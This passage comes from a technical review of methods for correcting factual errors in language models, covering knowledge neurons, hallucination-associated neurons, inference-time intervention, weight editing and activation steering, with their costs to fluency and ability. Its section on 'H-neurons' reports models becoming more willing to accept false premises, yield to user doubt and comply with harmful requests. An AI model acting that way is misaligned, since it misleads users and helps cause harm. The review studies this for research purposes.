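The damage to other relations is much smaller than the effect on the target, but the last column averages over all 33 of them. If each relation counts equally, a 10.1% rise could mean that perplexity rose by about a tenth on every relation, or that it slightly more than doubled on three and stayed the same on the other 30. Perplexity also doesn't show how many answers changed from right to wrong, and the erasure test had no control that removed 20 random neurons.

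### Evidence that the neurons do other work

*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same search to a rule of English grammar, that words such as "this" and "those" must match the noun that follows, as in "those horses" rather than "that horses". In BERT, the search found one neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". Suppressing these neurons shifted the probabilities of words that mark singular or plural. By the standard used for facts, the neuron shared by "these" and "those" would count as a knowledge neuron for the plural.

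Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store patterns in how words are used, and that these don't amount to knowledge. A method that finds neurons for a fact and for a grammatical rule in the same way can't guarantee that a given neuron serves only the fact. Comparing several wordings removes neurons that depend on the phrasing, but a neuron that favours singular nouns would remain if every wording required a singular answer. Changing that neuron to correct one fact could then affect the model's choice between singular and plural elsewhere.

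They also found that changing knowledge neurons had "only limited impact on categorical predictions", shifting probabilities but seldom changing which word ranked first. This fits the arithmetic above. Small changes in probability will break few right answers but also repair few wrong ones. To repair more, the researcher has to change more neurons or change them by more, which increases the risk to other facts.

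In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied the attribution method to the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small and found that silencing neurons had the opposite effect. Setting the 20 highest-ranked neurons to zero on each of 20 factual prompts made the right answer more probable on 17 of them, by 0.3 to 24.3 percentage points. The probability barely changed on two prompts and fell by 2.1 points on the last. The average change across all 20 was +8.0 points.

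Eight neurons also recurred among the top 20 on at least 16 of the 20 prompts, although the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". Balogh had previously grouped 27 neurons in this layer by their behaviour on ordinary text, and on average 7.3 of each prompt's top 20 came from that group. Several of the recurring neurons push the model towards common words such as "the", "in" and "and". He argues that such neurons control how much the layer adjusts a prediction, and that the facts arrive earlier, through attention. When he copied the activations of the top 20 neurons from one country's prompt to another's, none of the five capitals he tested transferred.

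If a neuron favours "the", silencing it makes almost any content word more probable, including the right answer. This may be all that happened on many of the 17 prompts. Balogh measured the probability of the right answer but not its lead over rival answers, so the result doesn't show whether silencing would turn a wrong capital into a right one. Silencing also affects more than facts. Removing 20 of his 27 neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 2.1%, and he suggests that these neurons help predict common words, which is a frequent task, but make the model worse at predicting rarer factual answers.

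Differences in method partly explain the contradiction with the original study. Silencing a single neuron with a positive score should lower the right answer's probability. If silencing 20 neurons together raises it, either the ranking included neurons that strongly suppress the right answer, or the neurons interact in ways that individual scores miss. Balogh doesn't specify whether his ranking excluded neurons with negative scores. He also took neurons from a single layer and tested a model that continues a sentence, where "the" is often a plausible next word. In the original study, BERT had to fill a blank that called for a particular answer, and its knowledge neurons had been checked across several wordings of each fact. Balogh leaves open whether his conclusion applies to BERT. Twenty prompts in one small model are too few to settle the question, but they show that researchers can't assume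 silencing highly ranked neurons will weaken a fact.

### Erasing facts through neurons or through features

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, used Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters to test whether sparse autoencoder features are more specific to facts than neurons are.

To see when each kind of unit is active, they first chose five relations and identified the neurons and features associated with them. They then fed the model batches of 2,591 facts, varying the share from those relations from 0% to 100%. The features were inactive at 0%, and their activation rose steadily with the share. The neurons were already active at 0%, and their average activation hardly changed between 60% and 100%.

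This differs from the near-zero activations that Dai and colleagues reported on random text. The two results come from different models and different comparison text. Other factual prompts resemble the target facts more closely than random web text does, and a fix is most likely to damage them. The Gemma result therefore seems the better guide for judging a fix, and it suggests that scaling the neurons for one relation would also change the model's output on facts about other relations.

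Next they tried to erase facts. They invented 1,500 items of private information, such as a social security number for a fictional Alice, wrote each in six wordings, and trained the models on them. In one method, they found the relevant neurons and set all their output weights to zero. In the other, they found the relevant features and set to zero only the MLP weights that each feature depended on most. The results below are approximate.

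| Measure after erasure | Through neurons | Through features |
|---|---|---|
| Model fails to give the private fact | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Model fails to give it when reworded | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| Model answers unrelated questions correctly (locality) | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Relative change in perplexity | 0.3 | 0.1 |

After erasure through neurons, the models answered only about a fifth of unrelated questions correctly. The locality score doesn't include how many they answered correctly before, so it doesn't show how much they lost. If they had answered 75% correctly, neuron erasure would have broken about 73% of the right answers and feature erasure about 7%. The gap in accuracy between the methods doesn't depend on that starting point, because both began from the same models.

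The neuron method is also blunter, since it removes every output weight of each neuron it selects, and a single fact often activates 20 or more neurons. It damaged other facts more but erased the target facts less. A stronger intervention would normally do more of both, so strength alone can't explain the gap. Part of the reason may be that the neurons only weakly affect the target facts. In a separate test on ordinary facts, removing the most active feature after the MLP lowered the correct answer's probability by about 60%, roughly three times as much as removing one neuron did.

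The locality of 0.2 is hard to compare with the apparently much milder damage in BERT, where erasing a relation raised perplexity on others by at most 10%. Locality counts correct answers, while the BERT figure is an average change in perplexity, which can stay small even when many close answers flip. The Gemma models had also just learned the facts that the researchers erased, and newly trained facts may depend on different weights from facts learned in the original training. The Gemma experiment is good evidence that the choice of unit matters for collateral damage, but it doesn't show how much damage to expect from doubling a few neurons to correct an error.

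### Neurons that predict hallucination

Another line of research starts from errors in general and asks which neurons are more active when a model is about to get a fact wrong. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, studied six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each model they collected 1,000 trivia questions that it answered correctly ten times out of ten and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's MLP output while the model produced the answer:

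$$\text{contribution}_k = \frac{\lVert n_k w_k \rVert}{\lVert \sum_j n_j w_j \rVert}$$

They then trained a classifier to predict errors from these contributions, with a penalty that forced it to ignore most neurons. The neurons it used as signs of an error are called "H-neurons" (hallucination-associated neurons). H-neurons made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons in a model. On new trivia questions, the classifier distinguished right answers from wrong ones with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers built on the same number of random neurons.

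Predicting errors doesn't require causing them, so Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often the models did four things:

- accepted a question's false premise, such as one about the colour of a cat's feathers;
- followed false information in the prompt;
- abandoned a correct answer when the user doubted it;
- complied with a harmful request.

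All four generally became more common as α rose, by an average of about 3.0 percentage points per unit of α in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. The trend wasn't always smooth. Gemma-3 4B, for example, gave in to the user's doubts more often as α first increased, then less often as it increased further. The researchers interpret the neurons as encoding a general willingness to go along with the user, which they call over-compliance.

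For someone trying to fix facts, these are four kinds of collateral damage. Amplifying the neurons for some other reason would make the model somewhat more likely to help with a harmful request. Silencing them looks beneficial on all four tests, but the second test used only made-up information, so it couldn't detect whether the model also follows true information less often. Campregher and colleagues found a similar cost when they boosted attention heads on true statements. Someone who silenced the neurons to reduce hallucinations could end up with a model that makes poorer use of accurate documents.

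Gao and colleagues report no test of general ability or recall after scaling. They did use trivia accuracy earlier, to set the strength of the classifier's penalty. They chose the value that gave the highest sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the selected neurons silenced. This should have made them less likely to select neurons whose loss would badly damage recall, but they don't give the resulting accuracy. They say that simply suppressing or amplifying these neurons isn't enough for effective control and that future methods will have to preserve the model's usefulness.

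Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) filled part of this gap in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B, found nine neurons, and measured accuracy on 500 TriviaQA questions with five random seeds. They did the same in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the model, where they found seven neurons and used BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions.

| Setting | Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B, BioASQ |
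|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (α = 1) | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| H-neurons silenced (α = 0) | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| H-neurons doubled (α = 2) | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

Silencing neurons that supposedly drive errors made the models slightly less accurate. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell by 2.4 points, or about 12 questions in 500. Doubling the neurons' activations didn't help either, so neither change would fix recall on these questions. Cavus and colleagues report that both silencing effects are statistically significant and conclude that silencing random neurons doesn't reproduce them.

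That conclusion looks too strong given the last row. Changing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on TriviaQA, which leaves about one point as the effect specific to the chosen neurons. In MedGemma, changing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the loss from silencing the H-neurons. The significance tests compared the silenced model with the unchanged one, not with the model whose random neurons had changed. They show that silencing had an effect, but not that the chosen neurons mattered more than others would have.

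They also checked whether the search finds a definite set of neurons. Of 22 neurons selected in Gemma across three question sets, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons the search had left out. When they repeated the search on resampled data, the overlap between the resulting sets (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set) averaged between 0.45 and 0.69. The sets for TriviaQA and BioASQ had four neurons in common, but those for BioASQ and the third question set, NQ-Open, had none. Two researchers using the same method could therefore silence different neurons, with different side effects. Correlated neurons left active could also hide part of the effect of silencing the selected ones.

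### Why the results on hallucination neurons disagree

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found no significant effect on accuracy. They searched for H-neurons separately in six subject areas: general trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. Classifiers trained in one area worked poorly in the others, averaging 0.563 compared with 0.783 in their own area, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

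They then scaled the neurons in Qwen2.5-3B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 200 new questions per area. Setting the neurons to zero raised the error rate by 0.19 percentage points within the same area (p = 0.316) and by 0.01 points in other areas. Tripling them lowered it by 0.06 points within the same area and 0.42 points in other areas. None of these changes was statistically significant, and scaling random neurons did almost nothing.

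| Study | Models scaled | Neurons changed | What the researchers scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Six, 4 to 70 billion parameters | 1 to 35 in 100,000 | Four kinds of over-compliance | Up 2.4 to 3.0 points per unit of α |
| Cavus and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B | 9 and 7 neurons | Accuracy on trivia and biomedical questions | Down 2.4 and 0.9 points when silenced |
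| Vaddi and Vaddi | Three, 3 to 8 billion parameters | Under 100 in 100,000 | Error rate in six subject areas | No significant change |

The most important difference between the studies is probably what they measured. Whether a model accepts a false premise depends on how it treats the prompt, whereas a trivia answer depends mainly on whether the model can recall the fact. A small group of neurons could affect whether the model accepts false premises without much affecting its recall. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this explanation. It also fits the results of Cavus and colleagues, who measured accuracy and found a small effect.

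The two accuracy studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Only one of the six subject areas was general trivia. The others involved tasks such as choosing the right legal holding or spotting a vulnerability in code, which depend less on recalling a single fact. If silencing the neurons raised errors by 2.4 points on trivia and had no effect on the other areas, the average over all six would rise by only 0.4 points. The measured rise was 0.19 points, or about seven extra wrong answers in 3,600, which is too close to 0.4 points to rule out such an effect.

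The number of neurons selected may also matter. In Gemma-3 4B, the original study selected about 10 in 100,000, which would be roughly 35 neurons. Cavus and colleagues selected nine in the same model and, unlike the original study, labelled whole responses. They suggest both differences as possible reasons for their smaller effect. But neuron count can't explain everything, because the original study reports behavioural effects in models where it selected only 1 or 2 neurons in 100,000.

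Vaddi and Vaddi always took the model's most probable next token, which may have hidden some effects of scaling. Probabilities could shift without changing the top token, and so without affecting the score. Their figures are also net changes, which would stay near zero if scaling repaired as many answers as it broke. Counting repaired and broken answers separately, as described in the section on measurement, would distinguish a fix that changes no answers from one that repairs some and breaks others.

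In Vaddi and Vaddi's tests of Nemotron-4B, the classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, far below chance, so activity that went with wrong answers in one area went with right answers in the other. They warn that suppressing these neurons could increase errors outside the area where researchers found them. Their own scaling experiment didn't show this, but Nemotron-4B wasn't one of the three models they scaled.

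### Changing a whole MLP output

The effect of scaling a whole MLP output on other facts depends on everything the layer writes and on which of two failures caused the error. The hallucination study by Yu, Cao and colleagues identifies these failures as missing subject knowledge in the early MLPs and failed extraction by later heads. The study's remedy, fine-tuning, can add missing knowledge because it changes what the layers write, but unconstrained fine-tuning damaged many neighbouring facts in the tests by Meng and colleagues. Scaling can only change how strongly the layers write what they already store.

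This limitation matters most for missing knowledge. Suppose the early MLPs contribute 2.0 to Warsaw's score at "Poland" and 2.5 to Kraków's, and the later layers pass both on unchanged. Tripling the MLP outputs gives Warsaw 6.0 and Kraków 7.5, so the wrong answer's lead grows from 0.5 to 1.5. Silencing the MLPs removes the lead, but ablations by Geva and colleagues suggest that it also removes most of the model's information about Poland. If extraction failed instead, the early MLPs have already supplied "Warsaw". Amplifying them would also strengthen "Polish", "Chopin" and everything else they supply, and the later heads would still have to pick out the capital.

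Balogh offers a rare measurement of how the effect of a whole late MLP layer varies with the text. He compared GPT-2 small's predictions with and without the output of its last MLP on 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia. He sorted the tokens by how many of seven particular neurons were active, a rough sign of how predictable the context is. The table shows how much the MLP changed the average probability of the correct next token.

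| Neurons active, out of seven | Tokens | Change due to the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | +0.187 |
| 2 | 3,051 | +0.045 |
| 4 | 12,617 | +0.014 |
| 5 | 34,155 | −0.004 |
| 7 | 77,950 | −0.020 |

Silencing the layer would hurt predictions in unusual contexts and slightly raise the average probability of the correct token in predictable ones, which are far more common. Even in the most predictable group, the MLP moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of first place 3,530 times, so removing it there would break more than twice as many top predictions as it repaired. A researcher who looked only at the average probability would see it rise and conclude that silencing the layer improved the model on these tokens.

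These are predictions of ordinary text, and most don't involve recalling a fact. Balogh also tested facts directly with 160 prompts. He added up the contributions of this layer's neurons outside his group of 27, the ones most likely to hold facts if any do. The right answer ranked in the top ten on only 18 prompts. Most successes were completions with few plausible alternatives, such as "300,000 km per second". None of the 15 prompts about capitals succeeded. On the prompt about France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd, although the full model ranked it fifth.

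Amplifying a last-layer MLP output that favours thousands of other tokens over "Paris" won't make the model answer "Paris". No later layer can pick out the useful part, so tripling the output would raise those other tokens relative to the right answer on this prompt. Earlier MLP layers may behave differently, because later attention heads can still select from their output. Balogh found no comparable structure in the other eleven layers of GPT-2 small and hasn't tested larger models.

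## Do these fixes harm fluency and general ability?

Most studies that scale heads or neurons test only factual answers. The few that test more, such as the earlier experiments on temporal heads and on GPT-2 small's last-layer neurons, found little harm. There is much more evidence on three related kinds of change: adding a vector to chosen heads, editing weights, and steering a whole layer. Some of these changes left a model fluent but less capable, and a few stopped it from producing sensible text.

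### What each measure can miss

Cross-entropy (CE) measures how badly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale:

$$\text{CE} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{CE}}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the text, and $P$ is the probability the model assigned to it given the earlier tokens. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

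Most tokens in ordinary text don't depend on any particular fact, so an average over all tokens can hide the loss of a few facts. Suppose a model has a cross-entropy of 3.00 on a test text of 100,000 tokens, which is a perplexity of 20.09, and 100 of those tokens are answers to factual questions. A fix cuts the probability of the right answer from 0.50 to 0.01 at each of the 100 and changes nothing else. The cross-entropy at each of them rises by log 50, or 3.91. The model has lost all 100 facts, but its average cross-entropy rises by only 0.0039, and its perplexity goes from 20.09 to 20.16. If the fix also made every other token 0.4% more probable, perplexity wouldn't rise at all.

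KL divergence on ordinary text has the same weakness, because researchers average it over tokens too. In this example it would be about 0.0016 if the lost probability spread proportionally over the other tokens. But a gain at one token can't offset a loss at another, so KL divergence does detect changes that cancel out in perplexity.

N-gram entropy measures how repetitive the model's generated text is, with lower values meaning more repetition. If $f(g)$ is the share of adjacent word pairs in the text that are the pair $g$, the entropy for pairs is $-\sum_g f(g)\log_2 f(g)$. The entropy for triples is calculated the same way. A text that repeats "medicine" 101 times contains only one distinct pair, so its entropy is zero. A text of the same length with 100 different pairs scores 6.6. A random sequence of 101 different words would also score 6.6, so the measure doesn't detect nonsense.

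Broad tests measure general ability directly. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects, so random guessing scores about 25%. It is a poor test of fluency because the model only has to choose an option. A model may also recognise the right answer among the options when it can no longer produce it unprompted.

### Adding a vector to chosen heads

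In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make LLaMA-7B more truthful by changing the output of some of its attention heads. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that invite common misconceptions. For each head, they trained a linear classifier to tell true answers from false ones from the head's output at the last token. The classifier for the best head was 83.3% accurate.

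They then took the 48 heads with the most accurate classifiers and computed a direction $\theta$ for each, pointing from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. At every token the model generates, Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) replaces a chosen head's output $h$ with

$$h + s\,\sigma\,\theta$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along $\theta$ and $s$ is the strength, usually 15 or 20. A strength of zero changes nothing. Unlike scaling, ITI adds the same vector on every prompt, even where the head is normally silent.

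The table shows results on TruthfulQA for LLaMA-7B and for Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of it trained to follow instructions. Fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The main score is the truthful share multiplied by the informative share, so dividing it by the truthful share gives the informative share. The perplexity column assumes that the CE values use natural logarithms.

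| Model | True × informative | Truthful | Informative | CE on web text | Rise in perplexity | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% → 43.5% | 31.6% → 49.1% | 97% → 89% | 2.16 → 2.48 | 38% | 0.40 |
| Alpaca | 32.5% → 65.1% | 32.7% → 66.6% | 99% → 98% | 2.56 → 2.92 | 43% | 0.61 |
| Vicuna | 51.5% → 74.0% | 55.6% → 88.6% | 93% → 84% | 2.63 → 3.36 | 108% | 1.41 |

Truthfulness rose a great deal in all three models, but perplexity on ordinary web text more than doubled in Vicuna. Li and colleagues describe the increases in CE and KL as relatively low, but an increase of 0.73 in CE would be a serious loss of quality if it came from a fault in training.

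Some of the gain in truthfulness came from the model declining to answer more often as the ITI strength rose. The prompt told it to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, and the judge counted that reply as true but uninformative. The combined score for truthfulness and informativeness first rose with strength and then fell, so a researcher who looked only at truthfulness would choose too high a setting. On LLaMA-7B, putting example questions in the prompt worked better than ITI, with a combined score of 49.5%, and using both reached 51.4%.

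The direction of the push affected the damage to fluency more than its size did. At a strength of 20, random directions raised the combined score by only 0.7 points and CE from 2.16 to 2.19, while truthful directions raised the score by 11.8 points and CE to 2.41. Changing individual activations across many heads, instead of whole heads, raised CE to 4.01, which made perplexity more than six times that of the unchanged model. The combined score was still 39.2%, well above the unchanged model's 30.5%.

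Li and colleagues also list answers before and after the intervention. In three of TruthfulQA's 38 categories (superstitions, weather and subjective questions), ITI repaired 18 of 34 wrong answers and broke one of 14 right ones. This sample is too small to give a reliable break rate. After the intervention, the judge still counted one answer about the personality of people born in the Year of the Snake as true, although it broke off after the words "a personality that is".

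Without retuning, the same vectors raised accuracy on three other question sets, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real search queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. So the model got better at these questions while becoming worse at predicting ordinary text. In the first two tests, though, it only had to give the true answer a higher probability than one plausible false answer written by GPT-4, which is easier than recalling the answer. The figures are also net changes, so they don't show how many questions the model stopped answering correctly.

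In *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention*, Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues (2024) changed how the method finds heads and directions. They replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network and averaged each head's output over the last few tokens of the answer instead of using only the final one. The table shows how often LLaMA-2-7B ranked the correct answer first among the options.

| Question set | Unchanged | ITI | Non-linear ITI |
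|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 33.5% | 36.4% | 50.2% |
| ARC (school science) | 41.2% | 40.3% | 44.3% |
| MMLU | 38.5% | 38.6% | 40.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 27.3% | 30.5% | 33.9% |

On TruthfulQA, cross-entropy rose from 2.53 to 2.65 with the original method and to 2.85 with the non-linear one. The latter increase would be a 38% rise in perplexity. The original method slightly lowered accuracy on ARC and barely changed it on MMLU, where it had gained 4.5 points in the earlier study of the first LLaMA. Its benefits outside TruthfulQA therefore seem to depend on the model or the setting.

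The gains from the non-linear version are broader, but they may partly reflect tuning. The KL divergence of the original method was 0.12 in the ARC row, 0.04 in the MMLU row and 0.40 in the OpenBookQA row. The researchers computed KL on the same web text each time, so they appear to have used different settings for different benchmarks. If so, the table doesn't show what one fixed setting would do to all four abilities. The table also includes no test of generated text, because the model only ranked answers it was given.

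Hoscilowicz and colleagues recommend treating CE and KL as a sanity check and testing ability on a range of benchmarks. That seems right, since their most accurate version had a higher CE than the original method. The rise in CE could still be harmful, though.

### When one edit breaks the model

The worst damage to general ability in this literature comes from weight editing. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used ROME to insert one false fact from COUNTERFACT at a time, each time starting from the original model, and measured each edited model's perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences. Most edits looked harmless, but 77 in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama-2 7B pushed perplexity above 1,000. If the paper tested all 21,919 records, that is about 0.4%, 0.4% and 0.1% of edits.

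In the worst cases, perplexity rose from 68 to about 180,000 in GPT-2 XL, from 50 to 184,000 in GPT-J and from 37 to 7,751 in Llama-2. All three models then scored close to chance on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, and on HellaSwag, a four-choice test of sentence completion. On LAMBADA, they almost never predicted the missing last word of a passage. The edited GPT-J could no longer write coherent text.

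In the two GPT models, the subject of a dangerous edit was usually a single common word at the start of the prompt, such as "France" or "Minecraft". In Llama-2, it was usually a name ending in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr." Yang and colleagues used this pattern to generate 1,392 new edits, of which 469 raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity above 1,000. They found much larger weight changes in a collapsed Llama-2 model than in a stable one, but left the root cause to later work.

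Earlier studies could easily have missed these failures, because collapses this rare barely change an average over thousands of edits, and the standard measures don't always detect a collapse even when each edit is checked individually. The table compares two edits to GPT-2 XL, which scored 70.8% on PIQA before editing. Locality here means whether the answer to an unrelated question stayed the same.

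| Edit | Locality | N-gram entropy | Perplexity | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of Apple's Motion software → Microsoft | 1 | 612 | 6,275 | 54.6% |
| City of Vanderbilt University → Toronto | 0 | 643 | 68.4 | 70.8% |

The first edit ruined the model, even though it had perfect locality and lowered n-gram entropy by only 5%. The second edit failed the locality test but left general ability intact.

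To see how well perplexity predicts lost ability, Yang and colleagues used various editing methods to make 23 damaged versions of each model, with perplexities up to about 50,000. They ran the GPT models on three tasks and Llama-2 on six. Models with higher perplexity did worse on every task, with a statistically significant rank correlation each time. The correlation was weaker for Natural Questions and for SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, because scores on both reached their minimum while perplexity was still fairly low.

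Twenty of the 23 versions were spread evenly between the original perplexity and 1,000. For Llama-2, they were about 50 apart, so even the mildest had roughly twice the original perplexity. Perplexity is therefore a good way to detect collapse, as Yang and colleagues propose, but these results are little help in interpreting the small rises that a modest fix would cause.

In another experiment, closer to that range, they applied 107 ordinary COUNTERFACT edits to Llama-2 in sequence, leaving out the ones known to cause collapse.

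| Llama-2 7B | Perplexity | PIQA | MMLU (four subjects) | LAMBADA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.3 | 78.5% | 36.9% | 68.1% | 18.6% |
| After ROME | 37.5 | 78.0% | 36.8% | 67.3% | 17.3% |
| After MEMIT | 99.8 | 70.7% | 28.3% | 49.2% | 1.2% |
| Random guessing | – | 50.0% | 25.0% | 0% | 0% |

After ROME, perplexity rose by less than 1%, but the model answered about 7% fewer Natural Questions correctly. Part of that drop could be chance, but a drop is what we would expect from the worked example above. After MEMIT, the model kept most of its score on PIQA but lost nearly all of its correct answers on Natural Questions, which required it to produce facts from memory. A researcher who tests a factual fix with PIQA alone could therefore miss damage to factual recall, the kind most relevant to the fix.

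The result closest to a component-level fix concerns knowledge neurons, whose activations Dai and colleagues had suppressed or doubled in BERT. Yang and colleagues tested a related editing method, which finds a fact's neurons and changes their weights, on the first 1,000 COUNTERFACT records in the same three models. Single edits often caused collapse. This shows that changing a few selected neurons can do serious damage, but not that doubling their activations would, since the method edits weights instead.

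### Steering a whole layer

Activation steering adds a vector, scaled by a chosen strength, to the residual stream, usually at one layer and at every token. The vector is typically the difference between a model's average state when it shows some behaviour, such as honesty, and when it doesn't. A steering vector can point in any direction in the stream, so it can do more damage than scaling one head. Researchers have recently measured this damage more widely than the damage from component-level fixes.

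Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steered Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty at layer 26 of 80 and towards compassion at layer 29. They tested capability with MMLU and with MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two sets of open-ended requests whose answers another model judges. The unsteered model scored 82.2% on MMLU, the most sensitive of the three tests. Adding the same vector at every token lowered that score by about 13 points for honesty and 7 for compassion. Two versions that leave some tokens unchanged lowered it by between 0.1 and 16 points.

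The settings were chosen to keep coherence, a judge's rating of fluency and structure, at 90% or more of its normal level. With uniform steering towards honesty, coherence was 89 out of 100, compared with 95 for the unsteered model with an honest prompt. This check on fluency did not prevent a 13-point loss on MMLU. At higher strengths, uniform steering towards compassion reduced MMLU accuracy to below 25%, no better than guessing.

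Herbster and colleagues also measured cross-entropy, but on the steered model's own replies. They calculated how probable each reply was under the unsteered model, which tests whether the text looks natural, not whether the steered model can still predict human writing. The two versions of cross-entropy can disagree because repetitive text is easy to predict. The team measured repetition separately in ten-turn conversations. Under uniform steering towards compassion, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn, an increase that a test with a single short answer would have missed.

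Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a much larger loss of coherence in Llama 3.1 8B. They steered the model at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and impersonations of public figures, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies. Coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100, against about 88 when they asked for the behaviour in the prompt. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models.

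These averages overstate the damage at a well-chosen strength because they pool all trials, including very strong settings. As strength increased, the target behaviour grew stronger up to a moderate setting and then weakened, while coherence and relevance fell steadily. Steering did worst where the model needed facts. For public figures such as Marie Curie, it scored 51.4 for resemblance to the target, compared with 89.1 for prompting the same model. For personality traits, it scored slightly higher than prompting. Bas and Novak suggest that steering changes a model's manner but can't supply knowledge that isn't already active, and scaling a component has a similar limit.

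Even mild steering affects behaviours unrelated to its purpose. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) scored 67 behaviours, such as concision, initiative and refusal, in Gemma-3 4B, Gemma-3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered each model towards the 47 to 52 behaviours for which steering worked reliably, keeping the strength below the level at which text degenerated. For each prompt and each other behaviour, they fitted a line relating the behaviour's score to steering strength.

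Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale across the full range of steering strengths, while steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007. The design couldn't detect effects smaller than 0.10 to 0.12, so the true share of affected pairs could be higher. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which replies became either longer and more thorough or terser.

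Similarity between two steering vectors predicted these effects poorly, explaining at most 23% of the variation. Part of the reason is that side effects are often asymmetric. In Gemma-3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't predict both results.

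The sizes of these effects don't carry over to component-level fixes. A steering vector is the same on every prompt, and researchers choose its length to change the model's overall behaviour, whereas an attention head's contribution varies with the prompt and is usually a small part of the residual stream. The behaviours Ong and colleagues scored also didn't include accuracy on particular facts.

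Steering a layer and amplifying a head spread damage by the same route, because later layers read the sum in the residual stream regardless of which method added to it. Inference-time intervention (ITI) falls between the two. It changes chosen heads, but its additions within a layer sum to one constant vector, so it amounts to steering several layers at once in directions those heads can write. The damage from ITI is therefore a better guide than the damage from whole-layer steering to what happens when researchers change many heads strongly, though neither directly measures the effect of scaling heads.

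Pushing activations in random directions did little in ITI or in steering, probably because later layers make little use of most directions. Researchers pick a component for a fix because later layers or the logits respond to what it writes, so changing it is likely to disturb fluency and ability more than changing a random component of the same size. A random control can show that the target effect is specific to the component, but a harmless control doesn't show that the fix is harmless. Researchers also need to test the fixed model itself on ordinary text, free recall and a benchmark such as MMLU, at each α they consider.

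## Can a fix be confined to the facts it was meant for?

A researcher can try to limit collateral damage by making a fix weaker, applying it at fewer tokens or through finer units, or applying it only to questions the model seems likely to get wrong. Each option has a drawback, usually that it repairs fewer errors. Few studies have tried these options when scaling heads or neurons in factual recall, so most of the evidence comes from steering, editing and other tasks.

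### A lower scaling factor

In the invented example of the three capitals, α = 2.4 would correct the Poland answer without changing the Brazil one. Across thousands of facts, answers change at different values of α, and no setting corrects every error while keeping every right answer. Raising α is worthwhile only while each step corrects more answers than it breaks. In GPT-2, halving a boost from 10 to 5 lost few true answers after false statements and kept many more true answers after true statements, although the best setting changed with the wording of the prompt.

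Researchers can also choose the steering strength by first deciding how much disturbance to accept. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, did this with three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used KL divergence to measure how far each steering direction moved the model's next-token predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences, then compared the directions at strengths that gave the same small divergence. Without this matching, a direction can look better only because it disturbs the model more.

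Two changes that cause equal divergence on neutral text may disrupt a particular task by different amounts, which is an acknowledged limitation of the budget. Averages over ordinary text can hide the loss of many facts, so a budget for a factual fix should also cover neighbouring facts.

### Fewer token positions

Researchers can scale an attention head's output at every token or only at the last token of the question, where the model predicts the start of its answer. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) tested steering on 512 multi-step arithmetic problems. Steering before every step, or at further points as well, changed more outcomes than steering once before the first step, but most of the additional changes were for the worse. Even steering once didn't consistently improve the final answers.

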